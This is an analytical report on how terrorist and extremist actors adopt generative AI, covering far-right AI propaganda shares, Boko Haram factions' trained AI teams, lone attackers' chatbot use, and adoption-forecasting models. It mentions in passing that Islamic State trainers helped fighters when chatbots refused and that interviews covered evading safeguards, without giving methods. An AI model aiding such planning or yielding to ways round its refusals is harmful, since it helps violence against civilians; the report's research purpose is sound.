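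Wells judges AI propaganda to be more common on the violent far right than among jihadists, with examples from Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. The measured shares of AI content are still small. Democracy Reporting International counted AI content in posts by Alternative for Germany (AfD), the far-right party that used it most in Germany's 2025 election. For comparison, *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimated the share of AI-made images among those that users of all opinions shared on X about the 2024 American election.

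| Who posted | What researchers counted | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|
| Seven British extreme-right groups and activists on X, early 2025 | 62 of 4,664 posts | 1.3 percent, from 0 to about 2 percent for each |
| AfD party accounts on Facebook and Instagram, 2025 | Posts | About 7 percent |
| All users posting about the 2024 US election on X | Images | About 12 percent |

The last row shows AI images as a share of posts, while the other two show them as a share of images. Most posts contain no image, so the share of posts is lower. If, for illustration, one British post in five had an image, then 1.3 percent of posts would be about 6.5 percent of images. Sibley and Bowes also judged most images by eye because few were labelled, and they marked some as only potentially AI-made. The figures are not evidence that these accounts used AI images more than ordinary political users did.

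A few accounts probably produce most of the material. In the American data, 10 percent of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80 percent of the images. One anonymous account can also reach a huge audience, which a share of posts does not measure. In July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls in the English town of Southport, and riots followed. An X account that used AI in its anti-Muslim posts then received millions of views, according to GNET. It had a paid verification badge, which makes X show an account's posts to more people. Lopes Buarque (2026), in *The X factor*, studied two such accounts and argues that the platform's algorithm, fake images and conspiracy theories together helped fuel the unrest.

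People also post AI images on anonymous forums, which offer less personal fame. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) examined 66 AI-made images from the politics board of 4chan, a forum where users have no lasting names. About 29 percent were racist, the same share were antisemitic, and 70 percent showed a recognisable person. With no account to build up, these users presumably posted for amusement, for the cause or for strangers' approval in a single discussion. AI images can therefore spread without competition for lasting status.

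The British figures include one pair of close rivals, Patriotic Alternative and the Homeland Party, which split from it. Both campaign for the removal of migrants. Over about four months in early 2025, each posted four items that Sibley and Bowes judged to be AI-made or possibly AI-made, out of 551 posts for Homeland and 212 for Patriotic Alternative. These are too few to show whether either group was responding to the other. Britain First, which posted the most, had 27 such items out of 1,192 posts. Many of these advertised a rally or came during a quarrel with Grok.

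The quarrel over Grok began in May 2025, when Britain First's leader complained that its answers leaned to the left. Some users said they had stopped using it or preferred ChatGPT, and others called for a boycott of Grok's owner. As with the Islamic State's newsreaders, the objections came from the movement's own supporters.

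## AI in operations: Boko Haram's rival factions and attackers without a group

Outsiders can watch an armed group's propaganda videos, but they can't see a commander asking a chatbot how to plan a raid. Until 2026, public evidence on AI in operations therefore came mostly from arrests of people acting alone. The best evidence from inside an armed movement comes from north-eastern Nigeria, where the two main factions of Boko Haram both adopted AI while fighting each other.

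### The war between ISWAP and JAS

In August 2016 the Islamic State announced a new leader for its West African branch in place of Abubakar Shekau, who had led Boko Haram since 2009. Shekau refused to step aside. He and his followers became JAS, based in the Sambisa Forest, and those who accepted the decision became ISWAP, which was strongest around Lake Chad. The factions clashed from time to time until May 2021, when ISWAP fighters cornered Shekau in the forest and he blew himself up to avoid capture.

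ISWAP seemed to have won, but Bakura Doro, a JAS commander on the islands of Lake Chad, refused to join it. In 2023 his fighters pushed ISWAP off many of the islands. Whoever holds them can tax fishing, farming and trade. The factions have kept fighting each other, and both have fought the Nigerian army and the forces of neighbouring countries throughout.

### Trainers, laptops and AI units

Juelich published her full study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, on July 10, 2026, for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had last been involved in 2024. Few researchers get such access. Juelich said she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still had to build trust, according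 to *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by MCAC, a Maryland security centre.

Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) places them in 2025 and 2026, which agrees with Juelich's own account. Small Wars Journal probably confused the interview dates with the period the former members described. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a news agency interview with Juelich, gives that period as 2023 through 2024, with one person able to speak about 2025.

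Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP to use AI around 2023, in person and online, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. A former member told Juelich that the trainers used a projector to show the top people how the software worked. They also supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, and they helped later when a chatbot refused to answer. Former members of JAS said they had received AI training too, through different jihadist contacts.

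Each faction then set up AI teams of between five and 20 people. They worked behind the front line, managed the accounts, trained commanders and answered their questions. According to Small Wars Journal, leaders gave access only to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight.

The former members said they asked AI about almost anything, including captured weapons, repairs, explosives, logistics, security and the planning of raids. After an attack, they used it to work out what had gone wrong. One recalled losing 60 of the 200 fighters sent on a raid, and said the group had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. The uses were all conventional, though some interviewees were open to weapons that cause mass casualties.

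"Trial and error can kill you", one former fighter told Juelich, adding that AI gives accuracy. His remark is relevant to the caution that CSIS and others find among violent groups. If a chatbot can warn a group against some of its worst ideas before anyone tries them, it reduces p, the chance of failure in the adoption rule, when the group changes other methods. Bad advice would raise p, but interviews may miss the worst cases because the people who followed that advice may have died.

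### How far to trust the accounts

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities, and according to HSToday she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. In a bolder passage from the study, quoted by ASIS, she attributes complex operations, such as drone attacks on several sites at once, to simultaneous improvements in recruitment, intelligence, supply and communication, and says that no single improvement would have been enough. The two statements are compatible, but the second is much harder to check, because nobody knows what the factions would have managed with the same recruits and drones but no chatbot.

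The former members may not know how much AI helped either. Juelich believes AI skills spread between armed groups along the same routes that have long carried drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. If so, a camp that received an AI trainer may also have received a drone instructor or an experienced bombmaker at about the same time, and two years later a commander could easily credit the chatbot with what he had learned from one of these visitors. Former members also have reasons to shade their accounts. Some will want to seem useful to a researcher, and others will prefer to say a machine improved a bomb when they did it themselves.

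Attack counts don't settle how much AI helped. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* cites the 2026 Global Terrorism Index, an annual ranking of countries by the impact of terrorism, which records 20 ISWAP attacks in 2024 and 92 in 2025, with 384 deaths. But almost all the interviewees had left by the end of 2024, so the rise came after the period they could describe. They reported the heaviest use of AI in 2024, when there were fewer attacks. Training may take time to show in results, or the rise may have other causes, such as a change in where the army was stationed.

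The study also concerns older models, since most of the use dates from 2024. Juelich did not test whether the same users would get the same answers now. AI companies have since said that their safeguards are better, but outside testers dispute this. The models have also become far more capable, so it is unclear whether a trained team would get more or less help from them today.

These limits do little to weaken the most important finding for rivalry, that both factions organised themselves around AI. A former member can easily misjudge how much a chatbot improved a bomb, but he is less likely to be wrong about whether his faction had a team with laptops, who was allowed to use them and where the trainers came from, especially when people from both warring factions describe much the same arrangement.

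### Did either faction respond to the other?

Former members quoted by HSToday, eNCA, ASIS and the Washington Examiner talk about accuracy, fewer casualties, stronger explosives and helpful trainers. None of them mentions copying the other faction or trying to keep up with it. One would expect such accounts if rivalry mattered little.

The interviewees' silence about the rival faction is weak evidence, though. Articles about the study reproduce only a few remarks from 57 interviews. According to the Washington Examiner, the interviews covered who introduced the tools, how members used them and how they got round safeguards. Interviewees who weren't asked about the rival faction had little reason to mention it.

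It is also weak evidence of a rivalry effect that both factions took up AI within a few years of each other. Suppose that, once good chatbots were available, each faction had a 50 percent chance of starting in any given year, whatever the other did. After one started, the other would still have a 50 percent chance of starting within a year. If rivalry doubled the second faction's adoption rate, that chance would rise to 75 percent. Two rivals are therefore only one and a half times as likely to start within a year of each other if rivalry has this strong effect than if it has none. Five such pairs, with no exceptions, would favour rivalry by less than eight to one. For Boko Haram, even the gap is unknown, because HSToday dates the training that ISWAP received but not the training that JAS received.

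The evidence about the trainers suggests that JAS was not racing to catch up with ISWAP. If it had been, it could have learned from ISWAP's defectors and prisoners, who spoke the same languages and had often served in the same units. Instead it learned from outsiders, as ISWAP had. Horowitz found a similar pattern in suicide bombing, where almost every adopter had a link to an earlier user. But knowing who the trainers were does not tell us who sought the training. JAS may have looked for a trainer because it had heard about ISWAP's, in which case rivalry would have led it to seek outside help.

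The strongest case for rivalry as an explanation rests on ISWAP's situation in 2023. The Islamic State's trainers arrived at about the time JAS was taking the islands, and a faction losing ground has good reason to ask its patron for help. But the Islamic State may have been offering the same help to all its branches. Juelich argues that it spreads technical skills across them and that similar training has probably reached others. Reports of AI courses for ISKP's propaganda staff in 2023, if accurate, would fit a programme for the whole movement.

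Comparing the Islamic State's branches could show whether local rivalry influenced where it sent trainers. Its branch in Mozambique has no jihadist rival nearby, while ISWAP and the branch in the Sahel both do. If trainers reached Mozambique at about the same time as Nigeria, the programme did not depend on local rivalry. If they went first to the branches that were fighting other jihadists, rivalry probably influenced the choice. Competition between the parent movements could also matter. Nobody has publicly identified the contacts who trained JAS, but if they came from al-Qaeda's network, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State may each have been teaching its own side partly in response to the other.

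Pressure from the army explains some uses of AI better than either rivalry or training does. Carnegie Endowment (2025) includes Nigeria's war with Boko Haram among conflicts in which each side keeps adapting to the other's technology. The Nigerian army had dug trenches around its bases to stop ISWAP's motorcycles, a problem JAS had no part in creating. ISWAP members asked AI how to get across the trenches. They had seen motorcycles jump gaps in a film, and they practised. According to a former member, they could jump the trenches at the next attack.

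But the army had been fighting Boko Haram since 2009, so military pressure explains why the factions wanted help, though not why they turned to chatbots in 2023. The timing also depended on the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the arrival of people who could teach commanders to use such tools.

The two factions' AI units were also alike. One faction may have copied the other, or both may have feared surveillance. A chatbot account can expose a camp to anyone watching the network, so a commander worried about this would limit access to a few people he trusted. The similarity could also come from the command structure that both factions inherited when they split.

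AI companies outside Nigeria may hold some of the missing dates, because they record when each account was opened and what its user asked. If a company could link accounts to one faction or the other, it could see which faction started first and whether the other began soon after. But Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert interviewed by the Washington Examiner, points out that AI companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the picture and have no safe way to combine it. Juelich could also return to the same people and ask when they first heard that the other side was using AI.

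### Slow adoption or hidden adoption

Ten months before Juelich's study appeared, Wells described terrorists' use of generative AI as largely ad hoc and experimental, and found it hard to argue that the technology had transformed anything. GNET had reached a similar view of Africa in June 2025, calling AI use by the continent's terrorist groups "emerging, with little sophistication". According to an article it cited, ISWAP was using AI to edit videos and written messages. If Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP had by then been training commanders for about two years.

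Most of the disagreement comes from where each researcher looked. Wells worked from public propaganda, arrests and trials. The Boko Haram teams published nothing about their work, kept it from most of their own fighters and operated where few of them would ever stand trial in open court. Someone using only public evidence would have seen ISWAP's edited videos and concluded, as the GNET article did, that the group used AI for editing.

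Wells and Juelich also asked different questions. Wells asked whether AI had changed what terrorists could do, and saw no public case in which it had given them anything that would have been hard to get elsewhere. Juelich showed that two factions had built AI into their organisation, which is compatible with AI having only a modest effect on what they could do. Wells was wrong about how far adoption had gone in at least one movement, but his doubts about AI's impact remain reasonable.

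Boko Haram may also be unusual. Juelich's report calls it one of the most adaptable violent groups, and it had a patron with a worldwide network and an interest in teaching. A small group in Europe without that adaptability or such a patron might look much as Wells described.

Wells's finding that organised criminals had been quicker to adopt AI needs the same correction, and Wells warned that the comparison was inexact. The criminals used faked voices and faces to defraud people and companies, sold one another chatbots without safeguards, and produced false identity documents. People with little technical skill could now commit computer crimes that once needed an expert.

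Part of the gap may come from differences in reporting. A company that loses money to a faked voice has a reason to tell the police and its insurer, so researchers can count complaints about fraud. They have no similar record of commanders asking chatbots how to deploy their men. The visible lead of organised crime therefore overstates its real lead, by an amount that nobody can yet estimate. Criminals still have real advantages, because fraud gives them quick feedback and a market in illicit tools lets them buy what Boko Haram needed foreign trainers to provide.

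Wells does not consider whether fierce competition made criminals adopt AI faster, and his examples do little to support the idea. A man who defrauds pensioners is hardly competing with other fraudsters for the same victim, and he would use a better tool even if he had no competitors. Competition matters more among the people who sell the tools, since their customers can go elsewhere.

### Chatbots and lone attackers

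Attackers who belong to no group are a useful comparison because they have no rival organisation to outdo or fear. Rivalry like that between JAS and ISWAP therefore cannot explain their use of AI.

Wells gave three examples from the first half of 2025. A man who died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas in January had used generative AI in his planning. A 16-year-old who carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May had used it to prepare and to draft a manifesto. In June, New York police arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he said AI had helped him make it. Wells doubted that all three cases were terrorism.

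Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found a notable rise in AI use that year in their own database of plots and attacks. The plotters mostly used free, publicly available products. They asked questions, made pictures of the attack they planned, and had long conversations in which the chatbot adjusted its guidance to their situation. Earlier plotters had looked for much of this on forums and messaging applications.

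Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives a larger count, covering public cases up to mid-2026. Whether that count is high depends on the total number of attacks and plots. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) gives a total for the United States. *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the yearly terrorism report from the European police agency Europol, gives one for the European Union and reports that most attacks and plots there involved people acting alone or in small cells.

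| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wells, September 2025 | Examples of generative AI in violence, first half of 2025 | 3 |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Public cases of AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence | More than 30, across at least 11 AI tools, with links to more than 70 deaths |
| ISD, March 2026 | All violent attacks and disrupted plots in the US in 2025, with or without AI | 74 |
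| Europol, 2026 | All terrorist attacks that EU countries reported for 2025, with or without AI | 45 |

The increase from three cases to more than 30 can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Wells gave examples and did not try to list every case, while Tech Against Terrorism also included mass violence without a political motive and had almost another year of cases to draw on. Police and prosecutors have meanwhile learned to look for chatbot records on suspects' phones. Cases also surface months after the event, which complicates any forecast. The 70 deaths are the total from attacks in which AI played some part, and we can't tell from that total how many people would have lived without it.

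AI use among attackers was probably still growing, since it was growing among everyone else. If, for illustration, 30 percent of the people behind the 74 American attacks and plots had used a chatbot to prepare, that would make about 22 cases in one country in one year. By comparison, about 30 public cases from all countries is not a surprisingly large number, even allowing for the many that never become public. Attackers may be no more inclined to use AI than other people their age. Wells similarly predicted that AI would turn up more often in investigations, and warned that the increase might reflect wider habits more than innovation by terrorists.

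Some lone attackers compete in a loose sense. Parts of the online extreme right celebrate past killers and compare their death tolls, and a new attacker may want to be ranked among them. This might influence whom he attacks and how many people he tries to kill, but it gives him no particular reason to choose a chatbot over a search engine. The wish for notoriety is also much older than chatbots.

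For a lone attacker, AI may take the place of a group. During the Islamic State's caliphate, some members in Syria and Iraq, whom researchers called virtual planners, coached sympathisers abroad through messaging apps. DW quotes Dass, an analyst at RSIS in Singapore, who thinks lone attackers have to some extent turned to chatbots for this support but does not believe AI has replaced the human planners. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, wrote in a 2025 report quoted by Computer Weekly that gains from generative AI might be "incremental rather than dramatic" and would probably matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups.

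Hall reasons that people with no expert to consult gain the most from AI. The Boko Haram interviews complicate this, because those factions had experienced bombmakers and commanders and still thought AI was worth a dedicated team. A group can also use AI's answers in ways a lone attacker cannot, such as practising a manoeuvre with dozens of fighters and trying again after a failure. Neither Hall nor Juelich measured the benefit, so it is unclear whether lone attackers or groups gain more.

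Boko Haram's factions were organising their AI use in 2023 and 2024, while most documented cases of lone attackers using AI date from 2025 or later. If cost alone determined the order, lone attackers would have come first, because an individual can try a free chatbot for almost nothing, whereas the factions had to find trainers, buy equipment and create teams. Trainers may have made up for the extra cost. It is also possible that individuals were using chatbots just as early and that nobody checked their phones for it.

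### Which technologies violent people take up

In *Power to the People*, the American terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin gives a general account of this, which she calls lethal empowerment theory. She argues that violent non-state actors rarely work at the frontier of technology and usually adopt what others have already developed and sold widely. Her main historical cases are dynamite, which anarchists used in the late nineteenth century, and the Kalashnikov rifle, neither of which was invented by terrorists.

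According to the theory Broekaert and Clarke summarise, violent people tend to choose technologies that are accessible, cheap, portable, easy to conceal and simple to use. These technologies are available off the shelf and tend to arrive in clusters, so an attacker can combine several. Broekaert and Clarke apply this to the attack in New Orleans on January 1, 2025, when a supporter of the Islamic State drove a pickup truck into a crowd and killed 14 people. He had prepared with ordinary consumer products, renting the truck through an app and filming the area with smart glasses.

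Chatbots have most of the qualities on Cronin's list. They cost little or nothing, run on a phone and require no training for simple questions. They are harder to conceal than they seem, because the company running the service may keep the conversation and the police may find it on the device. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, no company holds the conversation.

Rivalry plays no part in the theory. A technology with these qualities should reach jihadists, cartels, neo-Nazis and solitary attackers, whether or not they have competitors, at about the time it becomes common among everyone else. Drones and chatbots have spread in roughly this way. Glazzard and colleagues describe older examples in CTC Sentinel. In the 1960s, commercial aviation gave terrorists a spectacular target just as television was entering people's homes and could show them the result.

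Cryptocurrency is a harder case for Cronin's theory. It was available to anyone online and easy to move across borders, and analysts expected terrorists to take it up quickly, but terrorists adopted it slowly. Wells attributes this partly to slow adoption by ordinary people. Cronin's list of qualities is loose enough to be adjusted after the event, for example by saying that cryptocurrency was never simple, so it predicts less than it appears to. Wells's explanation, that violent people pick up what the people around them already use, is narrower and easier to check. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI tools by the time he wrote.

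CSIS expects terrorist groups to exploit AI as it becomes part of everyday software. A propagandist whose editing program adds a translation feature will use it without needing a leader's decision. Most of this use will be trivial, and it will make a group's adoption of AI harder to date because there will be no clear starting point.

None of this explains why Boko Haram's factions built teams when most groups, as far as anyone knows, have not. Cronin's theory and Wells's argument both concern when a technology becomes available to violent people in general. They don't address why groups with access to the same tools differ. The Nigerian evidence suggests that trainers account for much of the difference, and rivalry might account for some of the rest. To test whether rivalry matters, researchers would need interviews like Juelich's in a movement that has trainers and chatbots but no rival.

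## Forecasting waves of AI misuse

Most of the public evidence on AI in violent operations comes from two factions in Nigeria and a few dozen attackers elsewhere. Forecasters have to use this evidence to predict what other groups will do and whether a misuse wave is coming. A misuse wave is a cluster of similar harmful uses by several actors within a short period, above the earlier level. Diffusion models forecast when actors first adopt something new, while contagion models forecast how often an act recurs once someone has done it.

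### Outside influence and imitation

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known diffusion model in 1969 to forecast sales of new household goods. Some of his buyers respond to advertising or news whatever other people do, while others copy earlier buyers. If F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product, the chance that one of the rest buys it this month is

p + q × F

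where p is the strength of outside influence and q the strength of imitation. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.10, 1 percent of the remaining buyers buy in the first month, and 6 percent a month do so once half of them own the product. New purchases peak after about 21 months and then fall, because few buyers are left. Without imitation, the first month would be the busiest.

By Moghadam's count, the average number of organisations using suicide bombing each year tripled from the 1980s to the 1990s, then tripled again in 2001–2007. Extending the trend in 2000 would have correctly forecast about 14 organisations a year for that period. Extending it once more would give about 43 a year, and the early figures give no basis for predicting where the growth would stop.

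To use the Bass model, a forecaster has to estimate how many groups will eventually adopt. Early growth is little help, because it looks much the same whether the total will be 40 or 200. Only 41 of the 233 groups in Horowitz's data had used suicide bombing by 2006, so a forecaster who expected every group to adopt it would have predicted far too many. Bass also assumed a fixed pool of buyers, whereas violent groups form and dissolve all the time.

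Different causes can also produce the same curve. Imitation produces slow growth followed by fast growth, but so does a tool that gets better and cheaper every month, as chatbots have since 2022. The number q combines copying an ally with copying a rival, and a forecast about rivalry has to separate the two.

Some researchers treat extremism like a disease. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) describes a model in which people move from being open to an ideology to being new converts and then committed fanatics, mostly through contact with those further along. The ideology persists only if its reproduction number, the average number of people each convert wins over, is above one. This threshold matters less for AI than for know-how that only a trainer can pass on, because a group can get a chatbot without meeting anyone who already uses one.

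### Attacks that set off further attacks

Seismologists forecast aftershocks with self-exciting models, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Researchers have fitted the same models to terrorist attacks. The expected number of attacks per day is

μ + the sum, over all past attacks, of k × ω × e^(−ω × days since that attack)

Here μ is the background rate of attacks that would happen anyway, k is the average number of further attacks that each attack directly sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.1 a day, k is 0.5 and ω is 0.1 a day. An attack then raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.15 a day, and half of the increase is gone after about a week. Each attack directly sets off an average of 0.5 more, and those set off others, so the long-run rate is 0.2 a day, twice the background rate.

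Such models predict short-term clustering, and the data often support this. Chuang and D'Orsogna cite a study of Indonesia from 1994 to 2007 that found a brief rise in risk after an attack. One explanation is that groups strike repeatedly before an opportunity passes, and another is that they copy one another.

A study of Fallujah, Iraq, shows how easily a forecaster could mistake a rise in the background rate of violence for contagion, in which attacks set off further attacks. Daily deaths there had three peaks between March 2003 and the end of 2007. The fitted model attributed the first, in 2004, mostly to contagion and the other two mostly to a higher background rate. If the researchers had assumed a constant background rate, the model would have had to explain all three peaks by contagion. For AI misuse, the release of a better chatbot raises the background rate for everyone, and a forecaster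 who ignores this will mistake the resulting increase for copying.

Another term in the model can represent the actions of another party. Researchers used it to study the Provisional IRA and found that its bombings increased much more after British forces killed Catholic civilians than after they killed IRA members. Researchers could measure how quickly one group responds to another by replacing the army's actions with a rival group's attacks. But the usual form of the model allows only increases, so a group that held back because of its rival would appear not to respond.

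These models suit acts that a group can repeat many times, such as bombings or AI-made videos. Each group adopts only once, so a model of adoption needs a rate that applies only until then.

### An adoption rate with allies and rivals

The following rate splits Bass's imitation term in two. All the numbers are made up for illustration. Each month, a group that has not yet adopted AI does so at a rate of

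0.02, plus 0.05 if an ally has adopted, plus or minus a rival term if a rival has adopted

The ally term is larger than the rival term because almost every group that adopted suicide bombing had a link to an earlier adopter. The rival term is +0.03 if rivalry speeds adoption, or −0.01 if it makes groups more cautious.

If a group adopts AI at a constant rate of r per month, the chance that it still has not adopted after t months is e^(−r × t). The median wait, when this chance falls to one half, is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r months.

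| Who has already adopted | Rival term | Monthly rate | Median wait in months | Chance of adopting within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ally nor rival | none | 0.02 | 34.7 | 21% |
| An ally | none | 0.07 | 9.9 | 57% |
| A rival | +0.03 | 0.05 | 13.9 | 45% |
| A rival | −0.01 | 0.01 | 69.3 | 11% |
| An ally and a rival | +0.03 | 0.10 | 6.9 | 70% |
| An ally and a rival | −0.01 | 0.06 | 11.6 | 51% |

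The sign of the rival term changes the median wait for adoption by 55 months for a group without an ally that uses AI, but by less than five months for a group with one. Such an ally already makes adoption likely, so a rival has little effect on its timing.

This result comes partly from adding the influences together. Suppose instead that a rival multiplies the adoption rate by 2.5 or by 0.5, which gives the same figures as before for a group without an ally. With an ally, the median wait would then be 4.0 or 19.8 months, a gap of 16 months, which is still much smaller than the 55 months for a group without one. But the chance of adopting within a year would be 88 or 34 percent with an ally, a wider gap than the 45 and 11 percent without one. Over several years, then, whether a rival speeds up or slows down adoption matters most for groups without allies. Over a single year, which groups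 it matters most for depends on how the influences combine.

### Telling a rivalry wave from a tool wave

Suppose a new product raises the monthly base rate of adoption from 0.02 to 0.10 for every group. Within a year, 70 percent of all groups adopt it, whether or not they have rivals. If instead one group adopts an existing tool and this raises its rivals' rate from 0.02 to 0.05, 45 percent of the rivals adopt it within a year, compared with 21 percent of unconnected groups. Both cases look like a wave in a worldwide total, so forecasters have to look at which groups adopt and in what order.

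| What to look at | Wave that rivalry drives | Wave that a new tool drives |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Staggered, with each group starting after it learns of a competitor's use | Nearly simultaneous, soon after a release, a price cut or a new feature in a common app |
| Who takes part | Groups that draw on the same recruits, donors or territory | Jihadists, neo-Nazis, criminals and lone attackers alike |
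| What they do | Much the same thing as the rival, or a visible answer to it | Whatever the tool makes easy, so uses vary with each actor's needs |
| Publicity | Groups advertise the use and compare themselves with the rival | Users seldom mention it, and investigators find it on their devices |
| What ends it | Ridicule, a public failure or the defeat of one side | Better safeguards, withdrawal of the product or a new countermeasure |

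The publicity row applies only to groups competing for an audience. For groups at war with each other, prisoners' accounts and captured equipment are better indicators than propaganda.

A third kind of wave spreads through training. Groups adopt AI at different times, as in a rivalry wave, so dates alone will not distinguish the two. But this kind of wave follows alliances and can stay secret for years. Signs include visiting trainers, shared accounts or equipment, and similar AI units in branches that have never fought each other. The Islamic State's reported training of ISWAP fits this pattern.

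Recent plots by individuals look most like a tool wave. Broekaert and Clarke mention neo-Nazis, Islamic State supporters and an adherent of efilism, the belief that all life should end to prevent suffering. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* lists attacks or foiled plots involving AI in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. People with so little in common were unlikely to be competing for the same supporters.

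The Sahel is a better place to look for a wave of AI misuse driven by rivalry. According to Broekaert and Clarke, two analysts suspect that al-Qaeda's branch there already uses downloadable AI models to help modify its drones, though the evidence is incomplete. If it does, rivalry would be a likely explanation if the Islamic State's branch in the region started using AI in a similar way within a year. That inference would also require no sign of a shared supplier or trainer and no similar rise among distant groups.

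### When reports arrive late

Juelich's study of Boko Haram became public in July 2026, but most of the AI use it describes dates from 2023 and 2024, one and a half to three and a half years earlier. A chart of AI misuse by publication date would therefore show a jump in July 2026, even though only outsiders' knowledge had changed.

AI misuse by individuals becomes public sooner than misuse by organised groups. Police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in April 2025, and a newspaper report on his conversations with ChatGPT, cited by Broekaert and Clarke, appeared at the end of August. According to CSIS, Indian investigators filed charges in May 2026 over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, reportedly noting that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. The public record for any recent month will therefore contain mostly cases involving individuals, even if organised groups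 use AI more.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when laboratories report infections late, and their correction works here too. Forecasters can record when each use happened and when it became public, then count cases by the date of use. From older cases, they can estimate what share usually becomes public within six months, a year and so on. Dividing each recent count by the share that should be public by now gives an estimate of the full number. The table shows invented figures as they might look at the end of 2026.

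| When the use happened | Cases public so far | Share usually public by now | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 15 | 75% | 20 |
| July to December 2025 | 12 | 60% | 20 |
| January to June 2026 | 8 | 40% | 20 |
| July to December 2026 | 2 | 10% | 20 |

The uncorrected counts seem to show misuse dying out, although in this example it is constant. The last estimate is also nearly useless by itself, because with only two known cases, the true number could be anywhere from about two to about seventy by chance alone.

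Estimates of the delays should come from years old enough for most cases to have surfaced. Recent cases would make the delays look too short, because a case from 2026 is in the record only if it surfaced quickly. Delays can also change. Inquirer quotes an expert who told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings and forensic reports increasingly document chat logs. If investigators now find such records sooner, a correction based on older delays will overstate recent use.

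AI could push the error the other way. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, notes that AI might make plotters harder to detect, either by giving them better advice on avoiding capture or by reducing their need to contact other people. Police would then foil fewer plots, so the number of known cases could fall while use was rising, and correcting for delay would not recover the cases that never become public.

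### Forecasts already published

Broekaert and Clarke base their forecast on a four-phase curve that Clarke and two colleagues set out in 2020: clumsy attempts, refinement, a sharp rise in effective use, and a contest with governments' countermeasures. They call the last phase "competition", but the term does not refer to rivalry among groups.

The two researchers apply the curve to the Islamic State and its supporters, and say that other jihadists may act similarly. They make predictions for the next 12 months and for a longer period, but rarely say which period a prediction covers.

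| Prediction | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|
| More attackers inspired by the Islamic State will ask ordinary chatbots for personal advice on planning | Almost certain |
| The movement or its supporters will spread AI-made propaganda through large networks of automated accounts | Highly likely |
| ISKP's classes for propagandists will cover AI | Highly likely |
| Supporters will use AI to identify individuals who might be open to recruitment | Highly likely |
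| Some drone methods from the war in Ukraine will reach branches in places such as Somalia, the Sahel and Afghanistan | Likely |
| The movement will run chatbots that give approved guidance | Plausible, and more likely as tools improve |
| Supporters will tamper with AI systems in civilian or military infrastructure | A distinct possibility |

Attackers' use of chatbots should grow along with everyone else's, which is the most confident prediction but also the least informative. It would be more useful to forecast whether attackers' use will grow faster than general use.

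Broekaert and Clarke infer these predictions from ISKP's endorsement of AI, supporters' eagerness to experiment, and a pattern of using AI to save effort, not from rivalry. Rivalry could affect the first phase, by leading a group to experiment because a competitor has, or the second, when a group can learn from a competitor's mistakes. It could also delay the first phase if editors fear ridicule.

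Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars other than those between great powers make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves. They break the expected harm into three factors.

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often groups or individuals try a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is the harm a successful attack causes. The forecast rates how likely each factor is to rise through three routes, using the British government's probability scale. On that scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 percent, "likely" 55 to 75 percent, and "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent.

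| Route, as AI advances | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

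Their near-term judgments are mostly lower. They see only a realistic possibility that AI help with planning will soon raise the attempt rate or the success rate, and they think AI-assisted coordination is unlikely to raise either.

Kempkey and colleagues use "highly likely" to mean that the success rate will probably rise, but not necessarily by much. They assume in every rating that capable AI will reach these groups, but do not try to predict when. The ratings cannot be multiplied into an estimate of harm. Kempkey and colleagues also warn that adding up the routes could count the spread of AI twice, because some routes share it as a cause.

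This model includes competition only as a barrier to cooperation between groups, alongside distrust and ideology. The three researchers think skills from war zones will not change the attempt rate, because better skills do not change what a group wants. Rivalry does affect what groups want, so it could change the attempt rate even if no group gained new skills. A group rushing to match a competitor might succeed less often, and one trying to look more restrained might choose less deadly attacks. If, for example, rivalry raised attempts by 30 percent, lowered the success rate by 10 percent and lowered severity by 20 percent, expected harm would fall by about 6 percent. Such restraint is most plausible in groups that depend on local people.

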